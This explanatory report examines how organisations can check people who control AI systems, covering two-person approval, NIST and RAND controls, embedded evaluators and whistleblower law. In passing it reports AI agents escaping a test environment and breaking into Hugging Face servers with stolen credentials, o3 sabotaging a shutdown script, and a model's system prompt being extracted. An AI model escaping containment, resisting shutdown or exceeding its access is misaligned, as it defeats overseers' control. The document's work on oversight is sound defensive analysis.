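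The experiment is therefore modest evidence that some models tend to side with a supervisor by default. It does not demonstrate the obedient workforce that Davidson and his colleagues fear, since nobody ordered these models to do anything improper.

The tilt was also easy to reduce. When the researchers added an instruction that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice, the extra cut fell from 9.7 points to 1.9 in the four models they tested. A general request to consider all stakeholders barely helped. In a real company, whoever controls the system prompt could add or remove the effective instruction. An engineer could add it to make the AI adviser more independent of the chief executive, but the chief executive could order the engineer to remove it.

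### Engineers as a check on their leaders

Employees of AI companies have sometimes blocked their leaders' plans. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. The later protests were smaller and involved sit-ins at Google's offices, which limits the comparison, but the two cases show that a company's tolerance for dissent can change.

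The dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is about a different kind of check, in which employees share what they know with outsiders. In July, a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

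OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly which information they had mishandled. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company also responded in an internal memo.

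The researchers give a very different account. Korbak, the technical contact for METR during the investigation, said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to human monitoring, believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. He had earlier co-written the study by Stix and colleagues on the risks of companies using advanced AI out of public view.

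Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied being the source of a press leak and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They also said that if OpenAI could suddenly fire people for normal conduct, everyone there would have to guess what was still allowed. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken and that the company denies it.

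Both accounts could be partly true. A message to METR might have been a normal part of Korbak's work and still have contained something that a written policy prohibited him from sharing. To judge the dismissals fairly, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how managers had treated other employees who did the same thing, none of which is public.

Whoever is right, OpenAI was able to remove three people with rare knowledge of its models' safety without any visible effect on its products. The removals may have a larger effect on the remaining staff. If they now hesitate to tell an outside investigator something awkward, OpenAI's leaders will face less scrutiny, even if they never intended that. The letter describes such a fear, but it comes from three people who have just lost their jobs and are not the best judges of how their former colleagues feel. A confidential survey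 of the staff who work with outside evaluators would be better evidence. Whistleblower law may give staff some protection.

### When each side has the advantage

Engineers have the most power over their employer when something has broken and must be fixed the same day. Given six months, the employer can hire someone else, change suppliers or train a colleague. Staff who want to influence a decision therefore do best if they act together and quickly, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, and if they have other jobs to go to. They are also better at blocking a change than at getting one they want, since blocking only requires them to withhold work.

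Leaders have the advantage when a task needs very few people, when other staff cannot see it, and when the organisation can survive the departure of anyone who objects. A large AI company can usually keep running after losing ten engineers. A hospital usually depends much more on its only engineer, so its director may have to grant a raise and accept the engineer's opinion on what the assistant can safely do. Even so, the engineer would probably lose an open fight, as Childs did.

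Better AI will probably help leaders on balance, because it makes staff easier to replace and lets fewer people carry out a large change. The shift may not be steady. At OpenAI in late 2026, an engineer who wrote the code that serves models was probably still in a strong position, but one who mainly watched training runs probably was not.

An organisation can roughly gauge whether its engineers or its leaders hold the power by picking a change its leaders might want to keep quiet, such as favouring a sister company's customers. It can count how many people would have to help make the change, how many others would see it, and how many of those could safely tell someone outside the chain of command. At FTX, very few people had to help, and the employees who noticed took their questions to the people in charge.

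## Controls inside the organisation: access, approval and shared knowledge

Gary Wang would have found it much harder to give Alameda special privileges if every change to FTX's code had needed approval from a colleague outside Sam Bankman-Fried's circle. Many software teams have such a rule, and some organisations now apply one to their AI systems' prompts and settings. The ideas behind it are much older than chatbots and appear in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards institute. US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, and many companies adopt it by choice.

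### Adding one sentence to a system prompt

Suppose the health insurer's assistant keeps telling customers that their plan "covers" treatments that still need prior approval. Ana, one of the insurer's engineers, wants to add a sentence to the system prompt to stop this.

She starts with a written proposal that contains the exact wording, the reason for it and examples of answers that should change. Without such a record, an engineer who finds the sentence two years later won't know whether it is safe to delete. NIST's control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each one with security and privacy in mind, document the decision, keep the records and monitor the results. The insurer's controlled changes should include edits to the documents the assistant searches.

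Ana then tries the new prompt on several hundred stored questions, including many about bills and appointments that it should not affect. This protects customers only from side effects that somebody thought to measure. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests of its instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers were too narrow to detect the harm, and employees were using different builds of the product from the public. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests, model by model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

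Next, Ana's colleague Ben reads the proposal and the test results and approves the change. This two-person approval prevents one employee from putting a private opinion or a mistake into every answer. The servers should reject any prompt that lacks a second approval, because people can ignore a rule that exists only on paper, and somebody at xAI got around a review in May 2025. NIST calls two-person approval "dual authorisation". *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires two qualified people who can tell whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved, and who are both accountable for it. A manager who approves a prompt she doesn't understand would not meet that standard.

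The insurer releases the new prompt to 1% of customers and waits a few days (engineers call this a soak period) before giving it to everyone. A fault then harms few people, but a rare fault may not show up during the trial. Suppose the assistant has 20,000 conversations a day and the new sentence spoils one in 1,000 (both figures are invented). The trial covers 200 conversations a day, so the chance of at least one spoiled conversation in five days is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and somebody still has to notice the fault.

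Staff are more likely to notice a fault if they monitor how the assistant behaves as well as reading complaints. When Claude Code was having problems, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ said the symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's later explanation, although the company did not confirm all her claims.

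The insurer's software records each of these steps in a log. To reveal tampering, it gives every entry a fingerprint, a short code that it calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If Ana secretly alters an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. She could recalculate them all if she controlled the whole log, so somebody else should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can propose, approve and carry it out alone. NIST's version, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, also keeps the people who administer access from administering audits, because they are best placed to misuse an account and could otherwise erase the evidence.

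If the new prompt causes trouble, any authorised person should be able to restore the old one without a second approval, because waiting would prolong the harm and two people have already approved the old version. A saboteur could use a rollback to undo a safety fix, so every rollback should alert the rest of the team.

Late at night on a public holiday, there may be no second approver awake, and the old version may have the same fault. An organisation can therefore keep an emergency account that one person can use alone. Logging in alerts several colleagues, access expires after an hour or so, and on the next working day the team reviews everything the person did. NIST's controls include managing temporary and emergency accounts. Without such an account, a two-person approval rule meant to prevent sabotage could keep a harmful assistant running all night. But a team that uses the account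 every week has in effect returned to single approval.

A hospital with only one AI engineer can't have a second engineer on its staff approve changes. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, guidance for state agencies, gives two reasons for dividing a task: a wrongdoer has to recruit a colleague, and a second person often catches honest mistakes. It also addresses agencies where one person performs every role. The hospital could ask an engineer at its supplier or at another hospital to approve changes, but that would give an outsider some practical control.

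### What a second approver is worth

Requiring two people to approve an action makes both harmful and legitimate actions harder to carry out. To compare these effects using invented figures, suppose that there are n authorised people, that each has a 1% chance (p) of acting badly in a given year and is unavailable 20% of the time (q), and that nobody's conduct or absence depends on anyone else's.

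With single approval, one bad actor is enough, and work stops only if everyone is away:

- Yearly chance that someone can do harm alone: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
- Share of time when nobody is available: qⁿ

With two-person approval, harm requires two bad actors, so the formula also subtracts the chance that there is exactly one. Work stops if everyone is away or if only one person is present:

- Yearly chance of at least two bad actors: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹
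- Share of time when fewer than two people are available: qⁿ + n(1 − q)qⁿ⁻¹

| Authorised people | Single approval: someone can do harm alone | Single approval: nobody available | Two-person approval: two bad actors | Two-person approval: fewer than two available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 4% | 0.01% | 36% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | almost never | 0.4% | almost never |

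For a team of five, the rule cuts the chance of harm from 4.9% to 0.1% but leaves about two and a half days a year when nobody can properly approve a change. A team of two would have about 131 such days and would probably be using its emergency account within a month.

Requiring two approvals also eases the conflict between security and dependence on a few people. Under single approval, going from two people to five more than doubles the chance of harm. Under two-person approval, the same increase raises the chance from 0.01% to only 0.1% and almost eliminates waiting. An organisation that requires two approvals can therefore train more people while keeping the risk low.

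The figure of 0.1% is too low, because an honest approver won't always recognise a bad change. If a bad actor can fool a colleague with a disguised change 20% of the time, the total chance of harm in a group of five is about 1.1%, most of it from one person deceiving another. Approvers can also make the same mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, as the bank required, and all of them misunderstood the same setting in the payment software.

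Approvers are least independent when their manager gives the order. Suppose the manager of five engineers demands an improper change, and each engineer would go along with it half the time. Under single approval, the manager needs one willing engineer and has a 97% chance of finding one. Under two-person approval, the manager needs two, and the chance is still 81%. The second approval hardly helps because the same pressure acts on everyone. The rule works better if the second approver reports to a different manager and can refuse without risking a bad appraisal, although both managers may answer to the same chief executive.

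Absences aren't independent either, because colleagues catch the same flu, take the same public holidays and sometimes leave together for the same competitor. In a team of two, staggering holidays makes the second approval harder to get. If Ana and Ben are each away 20% of the time and never at the same time, one of them is missing 40% of the time. If they always take the same days off, the second approval is unavailable only 20% of the time, but nobody is there on those days.

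### RAND's five levels of secrecy

An organisation that fears theft has to control what people know as well as what they can do to a system, and two-person approval covers only the second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for protecting AI know-how, each meant to stop a stronger kind of opponent than the one before. They leave each organisation to decide which know-how needs which level.

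| Level | Opponent | Separation of know-how | Some of the rules for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None | Basic account security |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords and logged transfers | Screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual behaviour, spot checks |
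| 4 | A leading state hacking group with about 100 people and up to $10 million | A separate encryption key for each compartment | Two people for access to the most sensitive know-how, compulsory leave, rotation of duties |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Separate buildings and suppliers; nobody works across the top compartments | Security clearance, no remote work on protected know-how, possibly living on site |

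Compartmentalisation means giving each person access only to the information their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the "central organizing principle" for protecting know-how.

The paper illustrates the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who selects training data. She needs to know how the choice of data affects another team's secret training recipe. At level 1 she can open the other team's files and read the whole recipe. At level 2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who provides a summary. At level 3 the summary passes through a monitored channel, and the first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert. At level 4 two members of the other team have to approve the transfer, and her copy contains a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5 Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An office whose staff can't see the technical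 content forwards her request, and two people hand over the answer on a storage device.

Companies already use some of these controls. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff who worked on the model o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

Compartments limit the damage from a spy because few people have the whole picture, but for the same reason they increase the damage from a resignation. Suppose 12 engineers all understand a system, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that 11 or more of them leave is negligible. Now divide them into four compartments of three. A spy in one compartment learns only a quarter of the know-how, but there is about an 11% chance each year that at least one compartment falls to a single expert or none. (These figures are also invented,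 and assume that people leave independently.)

Compartments may also make reviews less effective. After several reviewers missed the bug in Claude Code, Anthropic gave the faulty change to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found the bug when it had all the code repositories it needed for context. The company responded by giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories. One bug is weak evidence, and an older model missed it with the same context. But a reviewer allowed to see only one compartment will find it hard to notice a fault that arises where two compartments meet, as this one did.

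AI assistants can partly stand in for an expert who has left, but they make it harder to choose between restricting knowledge and sharing it. The RAND study warns that an assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal material from one compartment to people in another. Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions keeps secrets safer, but if a whole team resigns, the assistant may have access to no more information about the team's work than the remaining staff do.

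Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address theft and leaks, and consider sabotage and breakdowns only where they affect secrecy. At level 5 they allow no exceptions to the restrictions, even when systems are down, which rules out the kind of emergency access that the insurer needs at three in the morning. This may be reasonable for a laboratory protecting a training recipe from a foreign state, but it would be unsuitable for a hospital, whose assistant contains few secrets worth stealing and has to keep working for the many people who depend on it.

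The levels are based on specialists' judgment of which attacks were feasible and which defences were strong enough. The researchers did not test the levels on companies. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about measures that would slow research down, mostly over whether the protection justified the delay. Those from intelligence tended to think that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted it.

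### Spreading know-how without opening every file

Several old practices can reduce dependence on one person without giving everybody access to everything. Auditors and security specialists devised some of them to catch fraud, and these spread knowledge as a side effect.

NIST suggests rotating the people who give second approvals, so that the same two employees don't have years to collude. Rotation also means that more people learn how the system works. But in a compartmentalised organisation, someone who has spent a year in each of four compartments knows almost everything. The RAND study recommends rotation at level 4, but at level 5 it treats a move between top compartments as a rare event that may require a cooling-off period. Rotation is therefore less useful to an organisation with good reason to fear spies than to one that mainly fears resignations.

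During compulsory leave, somebody else does the absent person's work, and irregularities may surface. American bank regulators have long recommended at least two consecutive weeks of leave for staff in sensitive positions. Jérôme Kerviel took four days off in 2007. The following year, the French bank Société Générale discovered his unauthorised trades, which cost it €4.9 billion.

Some evidence suggests that job rotation and compulsory leave reduce fraud. In a 2022 report on about 2,100 cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that losses were roughly half as large, and frauds roughly half as long, at organisations with either practice. Such organisations probably have better controls in general, which may explain part of the difference, and the data exclude undetected frauds. The results also may not apply to AI. An embezzler often has to keep adjusting the accounts to avoid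 discovery, so a fortnight's absence is risky. A bias hidden in a model's training needs no upkeep, so the engineer responsible can take leave without that risk.

Leave is probably more useful for finding out what the remaining staff don't know. A handover drill looks for these gaps deliberately. Ben makes a change that Ana would normally make, while Ana watches in silence and notes where he gets stuck. They then fill the gaps together, which passes on some of the knowledge that Ana would never have thought to write down. Drills tend to rehearse the problems that people expect, so a few should involve a fault that a third colleague has planted in a test copy of the system.

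A team can write a full account of know-how that is too sensitive to share widely, encrypt the account and divide the key among several people. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key using simple geometry. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems do the arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.) By using a curve instead of a line, an organisation can require three or more holders.

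San Francisco would have had much less trouble in the summer of 2008 if its network passwords had been under such a lock. Passwords are an easy case because they either work or they don't. A sealed explanation of how an AI system behaves is harder to keep reliable, because it may be out of date after the next change of model and nobody will notice while it stays sealed. The team could open it once a year, ask someone from outside the compartment to make a change to the system using only the document, and then update the document. This person will learn some of the secrets, so the organisation has to choose someone it would trust with them in an emergency anyway.

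### What AI companies say about their own controls

Anthropic's promises after the problems with Claude Code cover several steps of the insurer's procedure. Besides adding tests, the company said it had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also promised soak periods and gradual release for any change that might make the product less intelligent. It did not say how many people have to approve a new prompt. The promises date from April 2026, before there were results to report, so outsiders can't tell from them how many bad changes the new checks have caught.

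Other published rules concern the security of model weights. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. The standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic promised less protection against employees who already had access to systems that process the weights, the few people with the most practical control. OpenAI had described a similar rule in 2024, requiring several people to approve access to stored weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security in line with RAND's earlier levels for protecting weights, with stricter levels for models that have more dangerous capabilities.

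Such rules protect an expensive asset from theft. They would not have prevented either of the unapproved changes to Grok, because both were edits to its system prompt.

Microsoft has focused on whether people can stop a running model. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models it develops itself. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. If a model passes work to other AI agents, those agents must also obey shutdown instructions. Users and operators can't override these limits.

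According to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Microsoft was not yet using the draft code to train models. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it from 2027.

Training a model to accept shutdown may not be enough. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told OpenAI's o3 to allow a script to shut it down, and o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 trials. Newer models may behave better, but an organisation should be able to stop a model without its cooperation, by cancelling the accounts and keys it uses.

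Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument in October. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven rules for companies that run AI models, under the motto "Trust the model the least". One is an emergency brake that always lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* reports that Nadella also wants tamper-proof activity logs.

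An organisation that installs such a brake has to decide who may use it. If any one of five people can stop the model, someone will almost always be available to do so, but by the invented figures above there is a 4.9% chance each year that one of them could stop it out of malice. That risk is worth accepting for the insurer's assistant, because a needless shutdown only means that customers have to telephone. Shutting down a model that helps to run a power grid could itself be an attack, so the operator might want a second person to confirm the shutdown within a minute or two. Restarting either model should require two people, because whoever stopped it may have had a good reason.

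A model that accepts every correction from authorised people will also accept one from an executive with bad intentions, a danger that Davidson and his colleagues describe. Microsoft's red lines would forbid some orders, such as one to help with a cyberattack, but they might not forbid a quiet instruction to favour a sister company's customers.

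## Checks from outside: publication, auditors, whistleblowers and law

When a chief executive orders a quiet change to a model, the engineers who approve it, their managers and the people who read the logs may all depend on him for their jobs. People outside the company don't, but they have to find out about the change before they can object, and they then need the power to stop it or access to someone who has that power.

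### Published rules for how a model should behave

Anyone can read the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic try to train their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI keeps earlier versions online so readers can see what it has changed. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and published a long new version in January 2026.

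In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have always needed. Davidson and his colleagues feared that AI would free leaders from depending on cooperative staff, and this passage is an attempt to preserve that dependence. The passage works only if the people who train Claude want it to, because they could also train the refusal away. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

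System prompts are more specific than these documents and change more often. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its chat apps, while xAI seems to have stopped updating its published collection.

Publishing rules for an AI system has some value even when nobody can check that the company follows them. An engineer who gets an improper order can point to the published rule. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publishes one prompt and secretly runs another takes a legal risk. Companies can avoid that risk by publishing nothing, which is a reason not to make publication voluntary.

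### Matching the published text to the running system

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a published prompt matches the one the servers are using. They can try to get the model to reveal its prompt, as Pliny the Liberator did with ChatGPT, but the model may invent or omit lines.

An assessor with an account on the live system could compare the two texts directly. If the assessor did this on 12 randomly chosen days a year, the chance of catching a secret change would be 28% if it lasted ten days and about 3% if it lasted one day. A program that compared the texts every few minutes would be far more likely to catch either change, provided that staff couldn't give it a false copy.

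Special hardware can make a false copy much harder to pass off. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the software, settings and weights it intends to run, in a public list that it can add to but not otherwise change. When a server starts, a chip inside it calculates the fingerprint of what the server has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the company's staff can't extract. The user's device checks the signature, looks for the fingerprint in the list, and sends a question only if it finds a match. Apple announced a system like this in 2024 for the AI requests that iPhones send to its servers. A company that wants to keep its prompt private could publish just the fingerprint and show the text to an assessor, who could confirm that the two match.

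The fingerprint covers only what the company includes in it. A chatbot that searches live posts on X, as Grok does, can give different answers even if its software and prompt stay the same. Matching weights prove only that the model is the one the company listed, and the company may have trained a hidden behavior into it before listing it.

A behaviour document is even harder to verify, because it describes what the company is aiming for and is not code that runs on a server. Outsiders have to test what the model does. If they ask 3,000 ordinary questions and get no suspicious answer, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is bad. With 20,000 conversations a day, the health insurer could still have 20 bad ones. Outsiders would also be very unlikely to detect a change that appears only in response to a rare cue with this kind of test, and the training records that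 might reveal one are inside the company.

### Assessors who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic acted first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team got company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

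OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The terms below come from the companies and assessors, some as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

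| Arrangement | Access | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of the company's risk staff | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
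| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one very large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |
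| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

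OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of its agreements with the assessors is aimed at changes to the settings of a product that customers already use. If an engineer added a partisan line to ChatGPT's system prompt in January, the assessors could fulfill their agreements without ever seeing it. METR has broader access at Anthropic and could perhaps ask for a prompt's change history, but the assessments it published in November dealt with the speed of Anthropic's research and the risks from automating it.

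Some of the evaluators want a wider scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

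An assessor who is already on site could check configuration with fairly little extra work. The assessor could ask for a list of everyone who can change the live prompt, pick 20 recent changes at random, and ask who approved each one and why. The check would also give the public its first independent count of how many people have practical control over a major AI system.

### What the assessors can tell everyone else

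METR tested Anthropic's terms on 5 November, when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had worked on it from August to October, using internal scores, records and conversations with researchers. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

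METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports and find a difference that outsiders could not have noticed from the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

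Readers have to take the redacted parts of METR's report on trust. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She wrote that the redacted details could speed up other AI developers, and accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day that a reason not to publish something did not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

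Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. In February and March, METR ran an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what it points out. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since evidence about research speed is closer to a trade secret. Information about who can change a system prompt is less sensitive than either, and a company could let an assessor publish the number of people who can do so without naming them.

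An OpenAI rule could make such an assessment difficult. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company from rumours and mistaken claims by employees, but agreement among staff may be the best evidence that only two engineers understand a filter.

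### Cost, leaks and goodwill

Outside assessment takes time and money. Apollo's six people will spend two person-years at OpenAI, and researchers will also spend hours answering their questions. A company with several thousand employees can easily afford that. A hospital can't, but it could pay its ordinary auditor to spend a day reviewing the list of accounts and the change history. This would probably reveal a missing approval rule, even if the auditor knew nothing about language models.

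Every outside assessor is another person who could leak or steal information. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping assessors on site and on company devices, as OpenAI does with Transluce. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, which is a sensible protection against spies but gives the company a say in who inspects it.

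The objection that outside review depends on the company's goodwill is much harder to answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But examiners have a legal right of access and regulators can order a bank to stop what it is doing, while the six METR employees have neither power at Anthropic.

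In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Companies can also lose interest in outside testing more gradually. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

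Assessors have some protection against pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, will report which requests for access the company refused, and will give an unredacted copy of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. A company that expelled its assessors would also attract attention, though it might accept the embarrassment if the alternative was worse.

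Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies should publish their evidence for everybody to examine. She considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Her argument is strong for dangerous capabilities, where even good assessors may be guessing, but much weaker for configuration. Auditors have checked for decades who can change a company's accounting software and whether a second person approved each change, and they could check a system prompt in much the same way.

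Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them and protect their independence. Public funding and a legal right of entry would largely address the concern in Plato's story of Gyges, that people who can act unseen will abuse their power.

### Whom an employee can safely tell

An engineer who receives an improper order knows about it at once, while an assessor only samples a company's work for a few weeks. Suppose one engineer at an AI company is told to add a hidden instruction that steers customers towards a sister company's clinics, and another is told to train a model to be secretly loyal to the chief executive. Whether the law protects them if they report these orders depends on where they work, what their jobs are and whom they tell.

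| Law | Who is covered | Whom they can tell | Hidden favouring of the clinics | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | Probably not | Only if it creates a danger of catastrophe or the company has broken SB 53 |
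| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Government agencies, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes it is illegal, for example because it deceives customers | The same |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of it through work | An internal channel or an authority; the press in some circumstances | Yes, if it breaches consumer law | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act or another law on the directive's list |
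| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Federal agencies, Congress and managers | If it breaks federal law | If it breaks federal law or the company ignores a specific danger to the public |

SB 53 is the narrowest, although it is the only one of the three existing laws written specifically for AI. Its definition of catastrophe requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biased chatbot would rarely meet that threshold. The engineer who edits prompts may also not count as a covered employee if another team handles safety incidents. Both engineers would usually be better off relying on California's general law, which covers any suspected crime or breach of regulations.

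The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It makes the employer prove that a dismissal was unrelated to the report. Staff can go to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger.

Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, introduced in May 2025, comes closest to covering reports of a secret loyalty. It would protect someone who reports that a company has not responded properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law.

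The recipients listed in SB 53 do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law gives no clear protection to an employee who tells an evaluator about a hidden change. This gap is serious given Tomek Korbak's account of losing his job at OpenAI over how he communicated with METR. Companies could close it by promising in writing that staff may tell evaluators anything relevant to safety. European companies could also appoint an outside organisation to run their internal reporting channel, as the directive allows.

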